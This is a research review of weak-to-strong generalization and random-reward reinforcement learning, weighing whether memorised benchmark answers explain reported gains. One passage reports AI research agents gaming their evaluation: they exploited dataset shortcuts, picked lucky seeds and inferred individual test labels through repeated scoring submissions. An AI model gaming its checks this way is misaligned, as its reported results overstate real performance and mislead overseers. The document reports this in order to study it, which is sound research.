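These results don't contradict Yao and colleagues, who discuss several of them. The targets are simple enough for a student to learn from the weak labels alone. A language model with random weights could not learn English and school science from a few thousand labelled questions, so these mechanisms can't account for the GPT-4 results without pretraining. They could still add to a pretrained student's gain, because ordinary finetuning also uses limited data and often stops early.

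### Representations or answers

In these theories, weak-to-strong generalization does not require the student to have seen the answers to the test questions, or even other questions from the same task with their answers. The student needs either features from which the correct answer is easy to compute or a training process that learns the pattern in the weak labels before the errors. Leaked answers would also be sufficient, since a memorised answer works just as well as the feature $R$, and the theories don't determine which of the two the GPT-4 student was using.

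The requirement for useful features can be hard to meet. In the model by Yao and colleagues, the direction $v_*$ and the curve $f$ determine every answer, so a well-pretrained student already has almost the whole solution and needs the weak labels mostly to choose a sign. The student finds $v_*$ without labels because the correct concept is also the most prominent pattern in its data. Such prominence is plausible for concepts such as "helpful" or "unjust", which people write about often. For a task that people do badly, the correct concept may be a faint pattern, or a prominent human misconception may be close to it.

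The theorem doesn't show how often that would happen, because it takes the alignment $\rho$ as given. For a real task, a linear probe gives a rough idea of how accessible the concept is, but fitting one requires correct labels, which would be unavailable for a task whose answers nobody can check.

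## Signs of leakage within weak-to-strong experiments

According to the theories, a student can beat its supervisor by remembering answers or by having good representations, and the PGR is the same either way. The published experiments give some clues about which happened, but few researchers set out to measure leakage, so most of the clues have more than one explanation.

### What the student knew before training

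In few-shot prompting, a model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of their 22 language datasets, including SciQ, Social IQa and three of the ETHICS datasets. For SciQ, the model gets a science question and an answer, and has to respond with 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Small models did badly, with or without examples. Accuracy rose steeply with size, and on many of the tasks, five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as finetuning for the largest models.

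The weak supervisor then labeled the five examples. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time would get one or two of the five wrong on average. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but the largest students did at least as well as students finetuned in the ordinary way on thousands of weak labels.

Critics have read this as a sign that leakage explains much of the effect. If five examples recover most of the gap, the student hardly needs to learn the task from its supervisor, which only has to indicate which task it is. Burns and colleagues would accept most of this, since they themselves explain the effect as eliciting knowledge the student already has. The disagreement is about how the student acquired that knowledge. A model that had read the SciQ questions with their answers would need only a few examples, but so would a model that had learned school science from textbooks.

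Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting should work best on tasks that are likely to appear in ordinary text. If so, leakage inflates the five-shot results more than the main results. Burns and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could do so by comparing prompting with finetuning on the old questions and on newly written ones.

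Another of their measurements counts against the idea that the correct answers could simply be read from the pretrained model. They trained a linear probe on the model's internal features using correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Finetuning the model on weak labels first, then training the probe on correct ones, gave 78%. The weak labels, despite their errors, had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's features, so the weak supervision did more than identify the task.

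*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives figures for open models at each stage, averaged over 15 of the language tasks and 12 pairs of models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
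| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of 0.46, close to the result for GPT-4. If guessing scores 50%, as in the original experiment, the student was 25 points better than guessing before it saw any labels, and the ceiling is 36 points better. But the student started 4 points below its supervisor and finished 3 points above, so training on the weak labels did help.

### The confidence loss

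The best results on the language tasks came from a method that relies heavily on what the student already believes. In ordinary finetuning, training reduces the cross-entropy (CE), a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the labels. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to "yes" on example $x$, and $f_w(x)$ the probability that the supervisor gives. Burns and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with

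$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training on a single mixed label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary finetuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student's answer stays "yes" and its probability rises slightly.

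For the largest students, Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ steadily from 0 to 0.75 over the first 20% of training. After about 13% of training, $\alpha$ passed 0.5, and from then on the mixed label was always on the student's side of 0.5, even when the supervisor was certain of the opposite answer. The supervisor still had some influence, because a student answer it disputed got a label nearer 0.75 than 1. Burns and colleagues also set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This gave the student correct information about the test, because they had balanced its classes, but they found that the adjustment made little difference for most datasets.

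With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student came close to the ceiling. The confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary finetuning for small students, and it did little when supervisor and student were close in size.

Leakage would make the confidence loss help larger students more. Larger models remember more of their pretraining data, and a method that relies on the student's own answers works best when the student has already seen the correct ones. Real understanding also grows with size, so it would produce the same pattern. Either way, the method needs the student's initial answers to be good. If the student had picked up a common misconception from pretraining, the confidence loss would reinforce it.

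Good prior knowledge did not guarantee a high PGR. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, the average PGR with the confidence loss fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, even though the student's pretraining data was the same. The student mostly copied the supervisor when copying was easy, whatever answers it had stored.

### Chess games in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues were most open about the pretraining data for chess. The GPT-4 corpus included chess games written as lists of moves, but only those between players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly a strong club player. The puzzles use the same format, so the pretraining text contained human-level demonstrations of nearly the same task.

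Chess did not give the high PGR that should follow if such demonstrations made a skill easy to elicit. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks. In some cases, students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without finetuning.

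A model that has learned to continue chess games may also have learned to predict players of different strengths. If the weak labels look like a poor player's moves, the student may start playing like one. In a related experiment that fits this guess, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, and the models became better at the average puzzle. On hard puzzles, rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as the model without finetuning, or slightly worse. There were no wrong labels to copy, but training on easy puzzles still didn't bring out whatever skill the model had on hard ones.

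The chess results don't refute the leakage objection. The ceiling model was pretrained on the same games, and a leak that helps the ceiling much more than the student can lower the PGR. The games also record the moves people played, which are often not the best ones, so the corpus contained examples of decent chess rather than the answers to the puzzles. Still, the results are good evidence that human demonstrations of a skill in the pretraining data don't guarantee that the skill is easy to elicit.

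Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's labels to train a slightly larger model, used that model's labels to train the next, and so on up to the student. This improved results on chess, especially for large students, but helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

### Reward modelling

On ChatGPT preference data, Burns and colleagues usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in size. This task had the worst result, and it is also where copied answers are least likely, because its labels were private. The best results were on the language tasks, whose answers are public.

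This fits the leakage objection, but private data is only one of several differences between the tasks. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. They didn't do this for chess or reward modelling, so those students had more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes. They estimated how much this could matter by "cheating", or stopping when accuracy on the correct labels was highest. This raised the PGR on reward modelling by only about 5 points, so the stopping rule can't explain most of the difference.

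One of their attempts to improve the reward-modelling result is close to an experiment on leakage. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and of the replies that the raters had compared. They included the replies that raters liked least and left out the raters' preferences. This extra training raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model given the same training. Combined with the cheating stopping rule, it gave a PGR of 30 to 40%.

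No labels leaked in this step. But Burns and colleagues point out that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, and compare this with pretraining leakage. The student could have learned what good replies look like from text that the supervisor could not have written. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but leave this for later work.

The result matters beyond reward modelling because it shows that reading more text about a task, without any answers, can make weak supervision work better. This comparison changed only what the model had read, unlike the tests of prompting and the confidence loss. The internet contains a lot of this kind of text for most of the 22 language datasets.

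### The same questions with different mistakes

The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes can also change the result. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, the dataset they use as their example of leakage. They ran a medium-sized GPT-4-family model on the questions and saved its internal features. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of these features, and the student was one that used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor's predictions exactly, and it performed hardly better.

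They then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping some of the correct answers until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels. The questions, features and pretraining were the same in both runs, so any leaked answers were equally available. The only difference was that the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes but not the random ones.

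Tests on other language datasets gave similar results. Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels fixed but varied which labels they flipped, for instance choosing the longest questions or those on which the ceiling model was least sure. The PGR varied widely across these choices.

Differences in the supervisors' mistakes could therefore explain some of the differences between tasks. For example, a small reward model might simply give longer replies higher scores, and a large model could learn that rule quickly. However, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes on all three kinds of task, including reward modelling, so this explanation needs more evidence. Burns and colleagues list the gap between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

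### A replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with two public models, Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It added two datasets to the original 22 and ran SciQ both with and without the supporting textbook paragraph, for 25 tests in all. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21.

On the other four datasets (three from ETHICS, plus OpenBookQA), the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had a ROC AUC above 0.999. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random correct item than to a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. EleutherAI did not explain these scores. It left the datasets out of its other results, which makes sense because the PGR means little when there is almost no gap to recover.

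A near-perfect score from such a small supervisor is strange, and memorisation of the datasets by both models is an unlikely explanation. In the planting experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a 774-million-parameter model still got 4% of the questions wrong after seeing each one with its answer 144 times. Meta flagged only 21% of OpenBookQA in its audit of the Llama 3 corpus and estimated a gain of about 3 points.

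More likely, something in the prepared data revealed the answers. The conversion to yes-or-no questions may have left a difference in format between correct and incorrect items, or nearly identical items may have ended up in both the training and test sets. A simple classifier with no pretraining could test this. If it also scored near 0.999, the leak would come from the prepared data and not from pretraining.

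The confidence loss beat ordinary finetuning on 16 of the 21 remaining datasets. EleutherAI regards this as weak evidence of a benefit (its two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079). It estimates that its model pair is in the size range where Burns and colleagues also found little effect. The replication therefore supports the basic finding that students can beat their supervisors, but it doesn't test the 80% result.

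EleutherAI also tried retraining a fresh copy of the student on the first student's predictions, and removing examples where a probe of the student's features disagreed strongly with the weak labels. Neither gave consistent gains. EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

The two copies of SciQ, one with the textbook paragraph and one without, could help in studying leakage. A student can find the answer by reading the paragraph, but has to remember the science when the paragraph is missing. If leaked answers inflated the PGR, the inflation should be larger without the paragraph. EleutherAI's post doesn't discuss this comparison.

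EleutherAI also chose a student whose corpus Meta had audited, and used five of the same datasets. If Meta released its lists of flagged questions, researchers could compute the PGR separately on flagged and clean questions. Neither Burns and colleagues nor EleutherAI did this, so their results average over contaminated and clean items.

### When the supervisor knows something the student doesn't

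*Great Models Think Alike* asks whether a student gains more when its supervisor makes different mistakes. It measures the similarity of two models by comparing how often they agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. For yes-or-no answers, ignoring the models' degrees of confidence, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

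where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two independent models with accuracies of 70% and 60% would both be right on 42% of the questions and both wrong on 12%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.54. If they actually agree on 77%, the similarity is 0.23/0.46, or 0.5. The full measure also takes account of the probabilities that the models give to their answers.

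Across the 12 model pairs and 15 tasks, students gained more from weak supervision when they were less similar to their supervisors beforehand (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. The study doesn't establish that dissimilarity causes the gain.

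The paper then looked at the test questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed. Where the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The paper attributes this to elicitation, since the supervisor could not have taught the student those answers. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to knowledge from the supervisor.

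If the student had memorized leaked answers, they should show up mainly on the questions the ceiling model got right. The ceiling model had the same pretraining as the student, yet it got the rest wrong, so leaked answers can't explain any knowledge the supervisor passed on for those questions.

However, 42.2% is weaker evidence than it may look. If the questions have only two possible answers, a student guessing at random would get half of them right. The questions that the ceiling model gets wrong are probably difficult, and two copies of the same model will often disagree on difficult questions after finetuning on different examples. A useful control would be to train a second ceiling model on other correct labels and measure its accuracy on the same questions. Only a student that did clearly better than this second model would have learned something from its supervisor.

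*Great Models Think Alike* also argues that the usual ceiling is too low. A student that answered correctly everything that either the ceiling model or the supervisor gets right would score 89.2%, not 86.3%. With this higher ceiling, the average PGR would fall from 0.46 to 0.33. A supervisor with different knowledge could, in principle, help the student exceed the usual ceiling.

### The claim that memory cannot solve the task

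The highest published PGR, 0.97, comes from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues had a team of AI agents work on weak-to-strong methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers prepared three tasks: predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, judging whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. Most of the methods the researchers had tuned by hand scored about 0.2.

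Wen and colleagues write that they made sure the datasets "cannot be simply solved by memorizing pre-training data". They don't describe how they checked this, and it may not hold for part of the maths task. The harder half of their maths test comes from the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Those papers contain at most 60 different questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and solutions appear on public websites soon after the contest.

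The student could have had an advantage over its supervisor because it was released later. Alibaba released Qwen1.5, the supervisor, in February 2024, around the time of that year's contest, and Qwen3, the student, in April 2025. The supervisor's training data is very unlikely to include any of these questions with their answers. The student's could easily include the 2024 questions and possibly the 2025 ones, which were two months old when it was released. A leak that helps the student and the ceiling model but not the supervisor can inflate the PGR.

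The claim is still plausible in one sense. The student judges candidate solutions that Wen and colleagues would have generated for this experiment, so no earlier text could contain them with their labels. But a student that remembers that the answer to a question is 204 can reject every solution that ends in another number without following the reasoning.

The poor baselines are some evidence that the student wasn't using stored answers. One baseline was zero-shot prompting, where a student with ready access to the AIME answers should have done well. However, Kocyigit and Yildirim found that finetuning can restore an advantage on contaminated questions that had nearly vanished, so a weak zero-shot result doesn't rule out stored answers. The 2026 AIME would be a better test because its questions are newer than the student.

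The chat data has a similar problem with dates. *HelpSteer2*, one of the two sources of training and test items, came out in 2024, between the releases of the two models, so its labels could be in the student's pretraining text but not in the supervisor's. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether they are, but if so, ordinary finetuning made little use of them, since the best hand-tuned method recovered only 23% of the gap.

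The agents found different shortcuts for the maths and coding tasks, which needed neither memory nor weak supervision. On maths, they noticed that the most common candidate answer to a problem was usually right. On coding, they grouped the programs by which language model had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct, and in some runs they executed the programs on tests. The first two shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions, so holding out harder questions did not guard against them. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

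For this reason, the agents developed their methods on the chat task, which Wen and colleagues considered harder to exploit. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out individual test labels. The method would therefore probably score somewhat below 0.97 on new chat data.

### Why the methods did not always transfer

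Several of the agents' best methods relied on what the student already knew. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used no labels to search the student's internal features for a direction that separated true from false answers. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method chose the end that agreed with the majority of the weak labels. Similarly, the student in Yao and colleagues' mathematical model needs the weak labels mostly to choose a sign. The agents' method then gave more weight to training examples on which this direction and the weak label agreed.

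Other methods relied less on the student's prior opinion. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them. It reached a PGR of 0.68, well above the hand-tuned baselines, so the gains on chat did not depend entirely on knowledge the student could already express.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat to maths and coding, adjusting only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the result worse on coding. They explain that it depended heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on coding than on maths.

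This failure shows that the method could correct the supervisor's mistakes only when the student's own first guesses were good. Otherwise, it replaced them with other mistakes. Leaked answers would improve a student's first guesses, and may have done so for the AIME questions, but a student can also be better at maths than at coding without having seen any test items. We can't tell from this result alone whether leakage played a part.

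The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's production training system and a private dataset of chat preferences. The method first asks the pretrained student which of two replies is better, using several prompt wordings and both reply orders, and records how strongly the student favors each reply. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of example, and combines the weak label with the student's preference into a corrected label. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction twice using the newly trained student.

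Wen and colleagues identify the method tried on Sonnet 4 as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the public chat data. On Sonnet 4, its best configuration improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' "most effective", but another method had a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data, and the trial did not test it.

Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step, where Sonnet 4's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited these preferences badly, because they only had it answer A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have worked better, but they did not try that.

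Burns and colleagues also had their worst result on private preference data. Both results are what we would expect if the leakage objection were right. But ordinary methods also did badly on Wen and colleagues' public chat data, where leakage was possible. Human preferences between chat replies may be hard to elicit with weak labels, whether or not the data are public.

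## Reinforcement learning with random rewards on memorised problems

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor's labels always carry some information about the right answers, so it is hard to tell how much of a student's gain comes from the labels and how much from what it already knew. The closest test of training with no such information is a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded models at random for their solutions to maths problems, and some of the models got much higher scores.

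The method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set. The team then repeated the training with different rewards.

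| Reward | Which solutions get a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Those that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each solution with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put some answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers can still give the model useful feedback. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward often goes to largely sound reasoning. Only the random reward is independent of what the model wrote.

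Changing the probability of a random reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from wrong rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the rewards were informative.

The gains also shrank on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME exams, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exams, which are newer than all the models in the study, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so 10 points is three questions. This comparison would be weak evidence by itself.

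Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards have a consistent effect because of a clipping rule in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for 16 solutions to the same problem, so a random reward is as likely to push a solution up as down, and without clipping the pushes should cancel out. The clipping rule discourages training from moving a token's probability more than 20% from its old value in one round. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. In their account, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. When they removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

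### Showing the model part of a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen was already likely to write the answers because it had memorised them. They couldn't search Alibaba's pretraining data, so they tested the model's memory by cutting off each question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and having the model continue the text. They then counted how often it reproduced the missing part word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

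One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the words up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly, solved it, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B completed the prompt as a different question and answered that.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%.

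| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. A model probably could not answer half of the MATH-500 questions without their endings unless it had seen them before. Qwen's score is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured for the same model on the complete questions, using a different prompt.

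The results for questions cut at 80% are less useful because a model can guess some of the endings. Llama was released before the AIME 2025 contest, yet it completed 10% of the contest's questions at that length. Guessing can't explain the scores at 60% and 40%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions from their first 40%.

A test's age alone doesn't determine whether a model has memorised it. MinervaMath dates from 2022, but Qwen recalled almost none of it. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3 models.

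### A test with no answers to remember

Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but this doesn't show that the gains came from memory. Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen is instead so good at maths that even noisy training helps it. If so, random rewards should also help on problems it had never seen.

They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. The expressions take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. For the training experiments, they used 700 training problems and 300 test problems at each of two lengths, 5 steps and 10 steps.

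Exact answers such as 8586.00036544592 are almost impossible to hit, so a reward of 0 or 1 would nearly always be 0. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and a correct answer $b$, the reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model gives 50.2, the first penalty is 0.1 and the second is 0.002, so the reward is about 0.9.

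With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. Random and wrong rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. When Wu and colleagues reversed the correct reward, performance collapsed. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

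The experiment is good evidence against the idea that any training signal improves Qwen's mathematics, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in the type of problem as well as in being new. Its long arithmetic problems leave little room for a change of strategy. If random rewards work by strengthening a useful habit, they could fail there because no habit helps much with multiplying decimals. New competition problems would be a closer comparison, and the small gains on AIME 2025 support the same conclusion.

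Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between the original responses and those after training with random rewards was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the 10-step problems. This is consistent with memorisation, but even without it, wording may vary by different amounts in prose solutions to competition problems and in chains of arithmetic.

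### Code, format and other explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a habit of solving problems in Python. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for solutions in words alone. After training with random rewards, over 90% of solutions contained code.

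They tested this by making the model begin every solution with a sentence saying it would use Python. Without any training, the model's accuracy rose by 15 points, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell by 21.6 points. When they rewarded a boxed answer only if the solution contained no Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared. Rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so the use of code can't fully explain the gains.

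Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of Qwen's answers to truncated questions. A model may have learned these problems from pages that solve them in code, in which case its habit of writing code is partly a memory of those pages. But Shao and colleagues report that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which memorised answers can't explain. It stopped using code when they gave the questions a different story, so it had probably learned a method tied to familiar wording.

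A simpler explanation is that the evaluation understated the untrained model's score. Wu and colleagues found that the chat template, a standard wrapper around each question, greatly lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores. Training largely returned the score to what the untrained model achieved without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them had underreported the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly evaluated. Shao's team reported in their post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did.

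The effect of random rewards also depends on the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards under four algorithms. Its performance stayed flat under the two without clipping, as theory predicts. GRPO improved it in one run and made it worse in another that differed only in the random seed.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the contamination account, reporting that random rewards also helped Llama and QwQ models. QwQ is another Alibaba model, so it may have been trained on the same problems as Qwen. The Llama result is harder to explain this way, but the paper's tests were also mainly on MATH-500. Some of the models were distilled (trained on another model's outputs), which could pass on habits or answers that an ordinary Llama lacks. Chen and colleagues also dispute that clipping itself is a useful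 training signal. In their analysis, it makes the model's outputs more predictable, which can help or hurt.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the memory explanation with measurements inside the model. Yan and colleagues tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. As Qwen trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They also traced the effect to particular layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling some of the neurons there.

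However, they partly assume their conclusion. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a better prompt format or a switch to code would produce the same change. They also count MinervaMath as contaminated because its score moved so much, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete almost none of its questions. On LiveMathBench, they found that correct, wrong and random rewards all produced a small gain on the same questions, which they think may come from better formatting. A more decisive test would sort the MATH-500 questions by whether the model could complete them before training, and compare the gains from random rewards in the two groups.

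Shao and colleagues have since moved closer to their critics. In the first version of their abstract, they said that spurious rewards could "elicit strong mathematical reasoning" and left the mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 version, they added that large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The evidence for memorisation of MATH-500 is strong, but it is still uncertain how much of the 21-point gain memorisation explains, because code and format could each account for a large part.

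### A no-information control for weak labels

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or wrong rewards as a control when testing a training method. The same reasoning applies to weak-to-strong experiments. If a student improves about as much with uninformative labels as with the weak supervisor's labels, its PGR does not measure what the supervisor contributed.

Researchers can't simply replace the weak labels with random ones. A random reward can leave a model's knowledge intact because it only makes the model's own solutions more or less likely, whereas a label supplies an answer from outside. Ordinary finetuning on random yes-or-no labels would push a student towards a probability of 0.5 on every question, so the student would probably do badly however many answers it had memorised. Researchers could therefore learn little about the ordinary weak-to-strong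 result from a low score.

Random labels would be a better control for methods that rely on what the student has already learned. In Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, the student's current answer eventually gets three times the weight of the weak label. A researcher could shuffle the weak labels among the questions and train with the same loss. If the student still came close to the ceiling, the 80% PGR would mostly reflect what the student had learned before this training. The same check would suit the method in which Wen and colleagues' agents used the weak labels to decide which end of an internal direction meant "true".

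For ordinary finetuning, a natural control is the student before it has seen any weak labels. In *Great Models Think Alike*, the student's average PGR rose from −0.58 to 0.46 after it trained on the weak labels, so the labels seem to have helped a lot. But Qwen's low starting score on MATH-500 is a reason for caution, since a poor prompt can make a model that hasn't been finetuned look much weaker than it is. The control should use the best prompt researchers can find without correct labels.

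Such a control measures what the supervision adds, but it can't separate skill from stored answers.

Qwen's memorisation of MATH-500 also does not show that the GPT-4 models had memorised the 22 language datasets. Llama recalled very little of the same test, and Qwen recalled almost nothing of MinervaMath. Qwen's memorisation is most relevant to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used a Qwen3 model as the student and took its harder maths questions from AIME 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the truncated AIME 2024 questions, and Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B.

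The partial-question test requires only the model and the questions, so anyone could run it on Wen and colleagues' student. It would also work on the language datasets with open students such as Llama 3 8B, but only the completion of the question would be informative there, because a yes-or-no answer is too easy to guess. Like most of the corpus searches, the test would miss reworded questions.

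## Weak-to-strong experiments on tasks the student never saw labelled

It is easier to keep answers out of a student's pretraining with images than with text, because an image model can learn from photographs that have no words attached. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues used such models to test the leakage objection they had raised to their own work, and other researchers have since run similar experiments.

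### AlexNet as supervisor, DINO as student

The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, so random guessing scores 0.1%. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for differently cropped copies of the same photograph. These networks don't process language, so researchers can't get answers from them by prompting.

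Burns and colleagues left the DINO networks unchanged and trained a linear probe on top of each. For a picture $x$, the network produces a list of features $f(x)$, and the probe computes a score for each category $k$:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$$

The probe's answer is the category with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$. Because the probe just weights the features and adds them up, it works well only if the network already gives different features to pictures from different categories.

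AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, and the researchers trained probes on those labels. That is about 40 images per category, and AlexNet would label about 23 of them correctly. The researchers tested the probes on the remaining 10,000 images. They measured the ceiling with a probe trained on the correct labels.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
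|---|---|---|---|---|
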